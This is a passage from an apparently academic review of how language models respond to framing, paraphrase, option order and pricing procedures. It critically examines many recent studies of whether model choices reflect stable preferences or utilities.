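Some of these changes may not be mistakes. A user who mentions the chance of failure may be worried about it, and a good adviser might take that into account. Sher and McKenzie's experiments suggest that listeners can pick up such information from a speaker's choice of words. However, most users would probably be unhappy to learn that a doctor's decision to quote failure rates had changed the advice they got from a chatbot.

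When the experimenters rewrote the prompts to state both probabilities in a standard form, the recommendation changed in only 7% of cases, about as often as between repeated runs. When they instead told the models to work out both probabilities and rely on those, it changed in 23% of cases. Rewriting the prompts is useful for anyone building an advice service, but it does little to explain the effect because it removes most of the difference between the two prompts.

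### Same choice, different probabilities

Counting choices can also hide a framing effect. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model TypeSafe AI built for use inside other software. Jev picks from a fixed list of options and gives a probability for each, rather than writing text.

On a version of the disease problem, Jev chose the certain option in all 500 runs with gain wording and in 97% of 500 runs with loss wording. Its choices showed a much smaller framing effect than people's do, but loss wording raised the probability it gave the gamble by 34 percentage points on average. Jev's reported confidence scores imply that this probability rose from about 5% to about 40%. Jev always selects the most probable option, so with two options its choice can't change until the gamble's probability passes 50%.

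That difference would matter to a company whose software acts automatically only if the model gives an option a probability of at least 80%. The software would go ahead with the certain option under gain wording but refer the same decision to a human under loss wording.

Imperatrice and colleagues then tried an edited scenario, and the effect reversed. Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 runs, and loss wording lowered the gamble's probability by 11 points on average. One edited scenario is not enough to tell which direction is more typical of Jev, but the result suggests that Jev has no general tendency to favour gambles when outcomes are losses.

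It is also unclear whether these probabilities measure anything like the strength of a preference. TypeSafe trains Jev so that its probabilities match how often its answers are correct, and the disease problem has no correct answer. A shift from 5% to 40% still shows that the wording affected Jev's output, but not that Jev developed a stronger preference for the gamble.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

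The most ambitious comparison of models comes from Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. They tested 20 models, six of which were intermediate versions saved during training, and gave the same choices to 360 Americans. There were three pairs of options:

| Option A | Option B | Average payout of A | Average payout of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 | $32.64 |
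| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 | $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 | $0.80 |

Each pair also had a loss version with the same numbers, such as an 80% chance of losing $5,000 or a certain loss of $3,500. Ge and colleagues varied the order of the options and whether the model had to explain its choice. They also presented some options as lists of 20 or 100 past payouts instead of stating the probabilities.

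The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly chose the option with the better average result. Their choices had a correlation of at least 0.86 with those of an imaginary person who always does this, and the order of the options hardly affected them. The second group was conversational models such as GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which developers tune for dialogue and which usually answer directly. Their choices had a correlation below 0.5 with the imaginary person's, and depended heavily on the order of the options and on whether the amounts were gains or losses.

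People's choices did not closely resemble those of either the reasoning models or the conversational models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the leading model most similar to people, but its choices had a correlation of only 0.42 with theirs. However, people were much closer to the reasoning models than to the conversational ones in their sensitivity to order and to gains and losses.

This last result is surprising, and the way Ge and colleagues measured sensitivity to gains and losses may explain it. If $p_{\text{gain}}$ and $p_{\text{loss}}$ are the shares choosing a particular option in the gain and loss versions, the consistency score over a set of comparisons $X$ is

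$$1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\left|\,p_{\text{gain}}(x) - \bigl(1 - p_{\text{loss}}(x)\bigr)\right|$$

A chooser gets the highest score by switching options completely between the two versions. Switching makes sense for someone who cares only about averages, because the option with the higher average payout becomes the one with the higher average loss. But someone who follows the textbook pattern from prospect theory gets the same score. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a person would switch completely, taking the certain $3,500 in the gain version and risking a $5,000 loss in the loss version. A cautious person who took the certain option both times would score zero on that pair.

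A group that splits evenly in both versions also gets a perfect score, because 0.5 equals 1 − 0.5. Ge and colleagues treated the 360 people as a single group, and its choices were much less one-sided than the models', particularly for losses. This may partly explain why people scored well.

More importantly, the experiment doesn't test description invariance. Winning $3,500 and losing $3,500 are different outcomes, so someone can treat them differently without being inconsistent. The results also don't show that reasoning models would pass the disease problem. In each of the three pairs, one option has a better average, so a model can choose by calculating the averages. That doesn't work in the disease problem, where the averages are equal.

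### Training or thinking?

To find out why the two groups differ, Ge and colleagues compared conversational and reasoning versions of openly available models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. In each case, the version trained for mathematical reasoning chose much more like someone who maximises average payouts. In saved versions of the Olmo models, the difference seemed to appear in the first stage after initial training, when a model learns to imitate example answers. Later stages had no consistent effect.

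Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is probably the main cause. The Olmo results make this less certain, because the conversational model started from an early version of the reasoning model, so it had received some of the same training but still behaved like a conversational model. Perhaps the cause is working through a problem before answering, rather than having learned to do so. These comparisons can't separate the two, because the reasoning versions have had the training and also work through problems before answering.

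Asking models to explain their choices doesn't resolve this. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most conversational models closer to maximising average payouts, but asking for a mathematical one often helped less. Ge and colleagues didn't control whether the model explained itself before or after choosing, and an explanation written after the choice can't improve it.

Another experiment offers some evidence that thinking reduces framing effects. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models about an imaginary vote in which everyone alive chooses A or B. Those who choose A survive, while those who choose B die if B gets less than half of the votes. When the prompt emphasised that choosing A would keep the voter alive, models chose B in 4% of trials. When it emphasised that everyone would survive if most people chose B, they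 chose B in 69% of trials. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models only went from 25% to 35%.

The gap between the prompts was 25 points with visible thinking turned on and 76 points with it off. Wang and Zhang describe this as an exploratory analysis, and the models in the two groups may have differed in other ways. The prompts also contrast individual survival with group survival, not gains with losses. Some of the shift could also be sensible. If everyone reads the same prompt, wording that makes B sound attractive increases the chance of a majority for B, which makes B safer to choose.

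The advice experiment is the best evidence that wording also affects reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Ge and colleagues place firmly in the reasoning group, changed its recommendation in a third of cases when the wording changed. In a smaller test with conversational prompts, it changed 14% of the time, compared with 57% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5, the predecessor of another model in that group, also changed a third of its recommendations. An adviser who works out that a 60% chance of success means a 40% chance of failure still has to judge how much risk is acceptable, and the wording may influence that judgment. Reasoning seems to help most when a calculation can settle the question.

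### What could cause the effect

Models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up the human tendency to avoid sure losses. This would explain why all six models in the experiment with cards showed the effect in the same direction as people, but it explains the size of the effect less well. A model that reproduced human choices would have a gap of 20 to 30 points and would often gamble under gain wording. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap that small, and it took the safe option 97% of the time under gain wording. Later training could have turned a mild human tendency into a strong one, but none of these studies tests that.

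The models may instead recognise the disease problem and repeat the published result. After GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had read some cards, almost all of their remaining gap came from the outbreak described in terms of deaths. They chose the safe option in 73% and 66% of runs of that scenario, compared with at least 96% in every other scenario. Jev's results weakly suggest the same explanation, since its probabilities followed the human pattern in the original problem but not in the edited one. Imperatrice and colleagues also gave Jev a famous probability puzzle, which it got right in all 500 runs, and an adapted version, which it got wrong in all 500.

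Recognition of the disease problem is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Without cards, the models also showed large effects for storms and wildfires, but those scenarios keep the numbers 600, 400 and 200, which a model could associate with the original. The advice prompts are stronger evidence because they look nothing like the disease problem and still produced an effect in every model. Recognition could also make a model more consistent, if it has learned that the two versions should get the same answer.

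The word "die" may have an effect of its own, which would fit the results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o but not those for some other models. With cards, Llama 4 Maverick chose the safe option equally often when it meant losing equipment and when it meant letting people die, in 46 of 90 runs each. GPT-4o-mini accepted a certain loss least often when only money was at stake, in 19 of 90 runs. In the advice experiment, the loss prompts used neutral phrases such as "not succeeding", and reviewers checked that neither wording made the consequences sound worse. Dramatic words are therefore not necessary for a framing effect, though they may strengthen it. A direct test would compare "400 people will not be saved" with "400 people will die", since Berto and Özgün's account of topics suggests that this difference should matter.

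A simpler explanation, similar to Kühberger's for human framing, may be that models tend to avoid whatever the prompt describes in bad terms. This would explain both the disease problem, where loss wording makes the certain option look worse, and the advice prompts, where it makes the proposed action look worse. It doesn't explain Jev's reversal in the edited scenario.

Finally, models that answer immediately can't write down the other description before choosing. The results for reasoning models support this explanation, but the advice experiment shows that reasoning doesn't always remove the effect. The obvious next step, which none of these studies takes, is to give one model both wordings of many unfamiliar problems, with equal averages, and switch its intermediate reasoning on and off. The studies also don't list any of the most capable general-purpose models available in autumn 2026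 as test subjects. The most recent they name are GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so these results may not apply to the latest models.

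## Format, option order and paraphrase in language models

Language models also change their answers after edits that introduce no new idea, such as an extra space or the word "view" in place of "opinion". By contrast, changing "200 people will be saved" to "400 people will die" introduces the idea of death. The order of the options can affect people's answers to surveys too, but most of these edits have no obvious human parallel.

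### Spacing, separators and political opinions

Format changes became a well-known problem in 2023, when Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied details such as capital letters, spacing and the separators between parts of a prompt. As Liu reports in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), accuracy ranged from 3.6% to 80.4% depending on the format. If the task had only a few possible answers, guessing would have scored much higher than 3.6%, so with the worst format the model was probably failing to give an answer that the scoring could recognise.

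Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested whether paraphrases change a model's political opinions. They used a popular online questionnaire of 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They put each proposition to two models in ten almost identical ways, for example asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". The temperature was 0, so random sampling couldn't explain the differences in the answers.

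Changing the prompt's wording switched Mistral 7B between agreeing and disagreeing on 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 on 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". On the questionnaire's map of political positions, both models moved further between wordings than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020, but they always stayed in the left-libertarian quarter.

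Röttger and colleagues had to press the models to take a side, so the prompts in this test warned that the user would lose their job if the model didn't choose an answer. Without such pressure, the same version of GPT-3.5 gave a usable answer to only one proposition. In a sample of 100 unusable answers from ten models, 95 stated that the model couldn't express an opinion. The contradictions are therefore good evidence that the questionnaire didn't measure a settled political opinion, but weaker evidence that the models had opinions that the wording changed. Both models are also long out of date.

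### Which option comes first

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested three models from 2024 for a range of biases. On opinion questions, the models chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. The first option may sometimes have been the most attractive, so this figure alone doesn't prove that position matters. In a cleaner test, the models compared two items, and the researchers checked whether the order changed their choice. It did in 30% of comparisons for GPT-4o mini, 56% for Llama 3.3 70B and 66% for Qwen2.5 72B. However, the experiment used temperature 0, which makes a slight preference for one position look large.

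A more recent model did much better when experimenters switched the labels. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* gave Jev, the model that picks from a fixed list, 285 decisions about whether to deal first with a person or animal in little danger or with an object about to be damaged. Jev faced each decision four times, and the experimenters varied which label stood for which action. In 90% of the decisions, it chose the same action all four times.

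A general tendency to put living things first doesn't fully explain this consistency. Jev put them first in 79% of its answers. If each answer had been an independent draw with that probability, all four would have matched only about 39% of the time. But Jev is a specialised system, and this result may not apply to models that write free text.

### Reworded instructions

Social scientists increasingly use language models to sort texts into categories, so they need to know whether another researcher's wording would produce the same data. Liu wrote 20 differently worded prompts for the same task, which was to sort 500 questions by the type of answer each called for, such as a person, a number or a location. GPT-4o mini was right 81% of the time with the best prompt and 55% with the worst. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 76% and 39%.

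For GPT-4o mini, two prompts gave the same label about 71% of the time on average. Liu suggests taking a majority vote across prompts, which raised agreement to about 95% when each vote used ten prompts. The 95% figure may overstate the improvement, because two sets of ten drawn from the same 20 prompts usually share several prompts.

Liu also asked the models to rate the truth of 1,200 political claims on a six-grade scale, and concluded that wording matters less when a task depends on factual knowledge. GPT-4o mini's average score ranged only from 0.755 to 0.770 across the prompts, but this score gives partial credit for near misses. When Liu counted only exact matches, two prompts agreed between 46% and 71% of the time, which is no better than GPT-4o mini's average on the first task. The apparent stability may therefore come largely from more lenient scoring.

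Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, asked a language model, from an investor's viewpoint, which of two business models was more likely to succeed. They ran each wording 20 times and measured the probability the language model gave to one of the business models. Rearranging the clauses changed this probability by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other wordings. Turning verbs into nouns changed it by about 17 points compared with the original. Replacing words with synonyms changed it by 3 points, which could be due to chance.

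An identical prompt repeated 100 times gave probabilities ranging from 68% to 92%. The comparisons between wordings use averages over 20 runs, which vary much less than single runs, so the larger differences are probably real. But they all come from one pair of business descriptions, so they are weak evidence of how much wording matters in general.

The largest shift given in the paper's summary, 85 points, comes from asking the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of as the startup's founder. An activist and a founder can reasonably judge a business differently, so changing the role also changes the question.

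### When the scoring is at fault

A model may give the same answer to two prompts and still get different scores. For example, a scoring program that looks for "A" may reject "the first option". In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters, using seven models, six standard tests and 12 prompt templates. The templates varied the instructions, the option labels and the way of asking for a response.

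On the multiple-choice tests, the usual scoring compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed answers and ignored what it wrote. With this scoring, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When Hua and colleagues instead had another language model judge whether each written answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

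Rankings of models became more stable too. The rankings of four open models with different templates had an average correlation of 0.30 under the usual scoring and 0.92 with a model as judge. On a mathematics test where the usual scoring already recognised equivalent expressions, rankings were stable under both methods. This is strong evidence that poor scoring explains much of the variation in earlier studies.

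But a model's overall accuracy can stay the same while its individual answers change. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each of the six tests. For 27% of the questions, the model was right with some of the 12 templates and wrong with others. On a test of very difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. These figures may understate how often answers changed, because they don't count switches from one wrong answer to another.

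Hua and colleagues treat the 73% as evidence that templates hardly matter. That is reasonable when comparing the overall ability of different models, but a 27% chance that the answer depends on the template is a serious problem when testing whether a model believes a particular claim. Scoring also can't explain the contradictions on the political questionnaire, where the models explicitly agreed under one wording and disagreed under another.

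### Judgments that survive paraphrase

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* found no reliable change in how often models put the person or animal first when the problem was reworded. The rate changed by 3 percentage points or less for three general-purpose models from 2026 (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K3). Jev's rate fell from 79% to 73%, but the uncertainty ranged from a 22-point fall to a 10-point rise. These are overall rates, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

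Changing the facts had a much larger effect. In ten further problems, the person or animal was in greater danger than the object. Kimi K3 put the person or animal first every time, compared with 17% of the time in the original problems.

The experimenters also edited the reasoning that some models wrote before choosing. When three Qwen3.5 models had written a sentence to the effect that living beings come before property, replacing it with a neutral one made them 10 to 15 points less likely to put the living being first. Paraphrasing the sentence didn't have this effect, so its meaning seems to have mattered more than its exact words.

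Another test used a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore described in 1942. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, but asserting it would be absurd, because asserting something implies that you believe it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 models 200 sentences like this and asked whether the sentences made sense. The models mostly recognised the problem. Rewording the second half of the sentences, or inserting extra material in the middle, didn't make any of the four model families accept them more often.

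Zheng and colleagues then kept the sentence and changed the situation. A pupil called Robin reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet, as her teacher has asked, and adds "but I don't believe that." Robin isn't asserting that the gate is closed, so her remark makes sense. Acceptance rose by an average of 53 points when the models reasoned first and 40 when they didn't. For an ordinary sentence that made sense in both situations, it rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without.

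This is what one would expect from models that respond to meaning. But each result averages over five versions of the question, so the models may still have answered some versions differently from others. The puzzle is also famous. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models applied a rule they had learned about the paradox rather than working out what Robin must believe. Applying a rule to reworded sentences still requires recognising what they have in common, but models may be less consistent without a textbook rule.

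### Texts that people also find hard

Some texts don't clearly belong in one category. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took classification tasks from 14 political science studies and used 100 texts from each. They gave the same instructions to 13 language models and 165 online workers, and classified the texts themselves. The models disagreed with one another more often on texts that the three researchers had disagreed about. Clarifying a vague set of instructions increased agreement among the researchers, and between the researchers and the models.

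This experiment compared different models, not different wordings given to the same model. But rewording probably has more effect on the same difficult texts, because a small change in emphasis can decide a borderline case. On the political questionnaire, most contradictions came from a limited set of propositions. A direct test would have people classify the texts first, then check whether a model's labels vary more across prompts for the texts people disagree on.

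Even then, disagreement between people would differ somewhat from disagreement between prompts. Two people who read an ambiguous speech differently can each have a definite opinion about it. If one model labels the speech differently whenever the instructions change, it probably doesn't have a definite opinion about it, though it may have one about clearer cases.

### Looking inside the model

Answers alone can't show whether a model treats two wordings as the same question. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Similar activations for two wordings would suggest that the model represents them similarly, even if its answers differ.

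Researchers often study activations with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to predict some property of the text from the activations. To build a probe for truth, they give the model many true and false statements and record its activations, $h$, at one layer. They then choose weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. To find out whether the probe survives rephrasing, they can train it on one wording and test it on another without changing $w$ or $b$. Success would show that the two wordings share some information that tracks truth, but not that the model uses this information when it answers. Failure could mean either that the model represents the wordings differently or that the probe learned some quirk of the training sentences.

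In 2023 the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes for truth in language models could fail on negated versions of the statements the probes were trained on. A probe that had found the model's representation of truth should have passed this test, although it wasn't a test of paraphrase, because negating a sentence changes its meaning.

Huang and colleagues trained probes to detect bias, and the probes were right 98% of the time on average. But they only distinguished between prompts that gave opposite advice, which a reader could also do. One prompt, for example, suggested that options listed first might deserve closer attention, while another explained that order is not a reliable sign of quality. The result doesn't show whether the model represents the same options similarly when their order changes.

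Huang and colleagues also altered the activations to counteract the bias. This reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%, which is better evidence that the activations affect behaviour. However, some of these changes made one model considerably worse at other tasks.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, compared framing with ordinary paraphrase in moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas. They retold each scenario to emphasise certain values, described the options' consequences as immediate or distant, or made an option's description more vivid. The table shows how often each change reversed a model's decision, with the rate for plain paraphrases in brackets:

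| Change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on values | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Immediate or distant consequences | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Vivid description | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

Vivid descriptions had no more effect than paraphrases, but emphasising values had about twice as much. Hwang and colleagues say all of these changes preserve the facts, but this is doubtful for some of them. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate". Someone deciding whether to remove the post could reasonably treat these descriptions differently. The rates for plain paraphrases are harder to justify, because each decision was a majority vote over several runs.

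Hwang and colleagues used a "logit lens" to see where the effect arises. This method estimates which token the model would favour if it stopped at a given layer. Cases where framing reversed the decision diverged from the rest in the middle to final layers. Some late difference was inevitable, because the researchers grouped the cases by the model's final decision. The lens can also miss differences in earlier layers that don't yet correspond to particular words, so it can't establish whether the two descriptions shared a representation at first.

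### Sensitivity to content, ambiguity and form

Rewording a prompt can change a model's answers because it changes the content, because the question is ambiguous, or because the model is sensitive to form alone. Counting the changed answers doesn't show why they changed, so Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, also measure the direction of the change. In one of their tasks, a model decides whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. If the model finds contradictions more often with a prompt that emphasises contradiction than with a neutral one, it has probably responded to the prompt's content.

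Several of the largest effects fit this description. Models answered differently when they had to take an activist's point of view, when an animal was in more danger or when Robin was reading aloud. These differences don't count against attributing attitudes to models, because a person with stable attitudes would also respond to such changes. The retellings that emphasised values probably fit the description too, at least in part.

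If the cause is ambiguity, clearer instructions should make the answers more consistent, as they did in the political science tasks. The model may have no settled answer to the ambiguous question but have one to a clearer version. Ambiguity may explain some of the variation in Liu's experiment. The most accurate prompt asked for the type of answer a question expects, while the least accurate asked what kind of answer someone asking the question would expect. People might also interpret these instructions differently.

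Sensitivity to form is the hardest kind to reconcile with having attitudes, because a change in form gives the model no reason to change its answer. The clearest examples are the choices that depended on option order and the political answers that changed between "thoughts" and "view", all from now-outdated models. Even an order effect may only decide between options the model rates about equally, as the default tariff did for the phone customer. Researchers could test this by making one option increasingly worse. If the model kept choosing that option because it came first, order would be affecting more than near-ties.

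## Prices, comparisons and anchors in language models

A model that gave the same answer to every paraphrase of a question could still violate procedure invariance. It might rank two hotel rooms one way when it prices them separately and the opposite way when it compares them. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested six models for this kind of conflict.

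### Two ways to ask what a room is worth

Each model received a short description of a user, such as someone who wants a low nightly price but cares about major differences in quality. In one kind of question, the model had to estimate the most this user would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room, without seeing a price. In the other, it saw two offers with prices and had to estimate how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. A positive answer means the user prefers the second offer, since its price would have to rise to make the two equally attractive.

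Suppose the user would pay at most $V_A$ for room A and $V_B$ for room B, and the listed prices are $p_A$ and $p_B$. The price change should then be

$$\Delta = (V_B - p_B) - (V_A - p_A)$$

For example, a model might estimate that the user would pay up to $200 for room A, which costs $150, and up to $320 for room B, which costs $240. Room A is then worth $50 more than its price to the user and room B $80 more, so room B could cost $30 more before the user stopped preferring it. If the model gives that figure as $70 when it compares the rooms directly, its two estimates differ by $40 but both favour room B. If it gives −$20, the direct comparison favours room A, and the preference has reversed.

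Ford and colleagues asked every question 15 times in separate conversations and compared the averages, so random variation between runs can't explain most of the disagreements. The table shows how often the two methods disagreed across 48 pairs of offers, and how often they clearly favoured different offers. The last three columns give the typical error that remains after fitting the best single set of values to all of a model's answers, as a percentage of the listed prices:

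| Model | Methods disagree | Preferred offer reverses | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 13% | 5% | 2% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 65% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 10% | 5% | 6% | 36% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 42% | 2% | 5% | 3% | 45% |

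Chance alone would produce a detectable disagreement in only about 5% of pairs. But the first column doesn't rank the models by consistency. Qwen has the fewest detectable disagreements and the largest error for hotels, probably because its answers varied more between runs, which makes a disagreement harder to detect.

These reversal rates are much lower than those of people who both choose between and price P bets and $ bets. But experimenters match those bets so that neither is clearly better, whereas many of the offers here differed too much for a pricing error to change which one was preferred. Hotels had the largest errors but only one reversal in 72 comparisons.

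The errors for hotels are larger partly because of the study design. The hotel questions involved only three rooms, so the fitting method had three values to adjust, compared with 19 for flights and 21 for apartments, and could absorb less of the disagreement. However, the direct comparisons, which don't depend on this fit, also show more disagreement for hotels. The two methods differed by at least a quarter of the average listed price in about half of the hotel comparisons and 4% of the others.

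Some of the hotel offers were also strange, such as a half-star room for $1,000 a night. If a user would pay at most $40 for that room and $200 for a five-star one, the formula implies that the user is indifferent between the half-star room at $1,000 and the five-star room at $1,160. A sensible user would refuse both, so a model that took the user's budget into account could violate the formula for a good reason.

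Models were also inconsistent when the kind of question stayed the same. Ford and colleagues compared a model's direct judgment of two offers with the sum of its judgments along a path through an intermediate offer. The two results disagreed in 6% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers split four simple changes, such as a longer flight, into 16 small steps, the average error was 11% to 36% of the listed price, compared with 1% to 8% for two steps.

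These judgments are all about what someone else wants. They show that the models had no single estimate of the user's values, but the models could still have preferences of their own. The descriptions also left out a lot, and a human travel agent who knew only that a client wanted "good value" might be just as inconsistent. Ford and colleagues didn't test people, but they suggest giving people and models the same questions to find out.

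### Willingness to pay inferred from choices

Other researchers infer what a model would pay from the options it chooses. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 models thousands of choices between hotel rooms in New York. The basic prompt didn't mention a user, so the choices are closer to the models' own than the judgments about users are. Five small, older models took the first option so consistently that their choices revealed nothing about the rooms. For the rest, Kireyev estimated how strongly guest review scores and the logarithm of the price affected the choice. If these weights are $\beta_{\text{review}}$ and $\beta_{\text{price}}$, the value of one extra review point out of ten, for a room that costs $250, is

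$$\frac{\beta_{\text{review}}}{|\beta_{\text{price}}|} \times \$250$$

For GPT-5.4 Mini the weights were 3.69 and −4.34, which gives about $212. Kireyev then changed the prompt for six models:

| Model | Basic prompt | Data format (JSON) | Price listed first | For a value-conscious client | Reasoning before answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $212 | $253 | $173 | $427 | $176 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $462 | $619 | $465 | $748 | $281 |
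| Gemma3 27B | $209 | $228 | $241 | $632 | not tested |
| Gemma2 9B | $70 | $43 | $98 | $215 | $37 |
| Qwen3 4B | $128 | $203 | $134 | $150 | $56 |
| Phi-4 Mini | $1,020 | no estimate | $1,406 | $1,063 | $147 |

Only the second and third price columns show the effect of changing only the format, and most of those shifts are small compared with their margins of error. The clear exceptions are Gemma2 9B and Phi-4 Mini, whose choices stopped depending on price when the rooms appeared as structured data. Mentioning a client changes the question, so a different answer does not show inconsistency, although it is odd that a "value-conscious" client makes models pay more for quality.

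Changing the procedure so that models reasoned before answering lowered the value of a review point in all five models tested. An older paper, *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), also found that choices depended on procedure. GPT-4 chose a larger, later payment over a smaller, earlier one 16% of the time when it answered directly and about 35% of the time when it reasoned first.

The models' ranking by willingness to pay for quality stayed fairly similar across the prompts. This resembles the human experiments with irrelevant anchors, where people's rankings of products were steadier than their prices. The resemblance is limited because Kireyev ranked models against one another, whereas the human experiments looked at how the same people ranked different products.

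Kireyev also compares the models with people. Published studies imply that guests pay between nothing and about $61 for an extra review point on a $250 room, while the median for 20 models was $269. Most of the human figures come from real hotel markets, where guests spend their own money, so the gap may be partly because the models' choices involved no real money.

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) used a similar method, with a model making 240 choices on a user's behalf. When they swapped the order of the two rooms, the value of a harbour view fell from HK$511 to HK$193 for Llama 3.3 70B and rose from HK$116 to HK$365 for GPT-4o. The HK$116 estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so GPT-4o's increase may be partly noise. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most recent of the three models, the value fell only from HK$264 to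 HK$241. Gemini's values were also fairly steady across paraphrases, while Llama's varied so widely that some were negative.

Longer descriptions had a larger effect. The value of access to the hotel's club roughly halved in all three models when the prompt didn't mention the included breakfast and evening cocktails. Adding a passage about sunsets and famous people's boats nearly doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the others. Reusens and colleagues treat this as a framing effect, but breakfast is a good reason to pay more for the club. The passage about the view is a better example of manipulation, because a hotel could say much the same about any room that faces the harbour.

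Neither study asked the models to state prices for the same rooms, so they can't show whether a model's prices agree with its choices. Ford and colleagues' comparison questions also asked for an amount of money instead of a choice.

### Stated principles and particular choices

Researchers can also ask a model for a general principle and then test whether its choices follow it. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions, each with several scenarios. They measured the difference between how often a model endorsed a principle in general and how often its choices in the scenarios matched it. This difference averaged 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

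Gu and colleagues conclude that minor changes in prompt format often change the preferred choice, but the changes in their examples aren't minor. One general question asks whether people put attractiveness before money when they choose a partner. The matching scenario tells the model that it is Peter, who earns $80,000, and asks which of two women he likes. Someone can believe that most people care more about looks and still choose the woman with the higher income. In another example, the general question is about sacrificing one life to save five, but one of the scenarios involves hitting two people to save five. These results show that a model's general answers don't reliably predict its choices in particular cases, which is also true of many people. They are weak evidence against procedure invariance.

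### Do models have coherent utilities?

The strongest claim that models have preferences of their own comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". From the choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, with an average $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ that allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is then

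$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $x$ has an average utility 1 higher than $y$, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

The larger the model, the better its choices fitted such a set of utilities. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

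The researchers sampled each answer repeatedly, asked each question with the options in both orders, and checked how sensitive the results were to the settings of their fitting method. Averaging over both orders is a sensible way to remove a bias towards the first option, but it also hides that bias. After averaging, a model that always picks the first option looks the same as one that is indifferent between the two. The fitted utilities therefore don't reflect this bias, which is one of the inconsistencies in question.

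A lack of circular choices is also a weaker result than it sounds, because a model that always preferred the outcome whose description came first alphabetically would have no circular preferences either. More importantly, a model's answers to one kind of question can be consistent with each other and still conflict with its answers to another kind, as people's choices between bets conflict with the prices they put on those bets.

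A consistent ranking also doesn't guarantee consistent amounts. Suppose a model judges room A better than room B by $20, B better than C by $20, and A better than C by $90. The ranking is transitive, but no set of prices fits all three judgments. This is how the largest models could have almost no circular preferences while the judgments of the models that Ford and colleagues tested didn't fit a single set of values.

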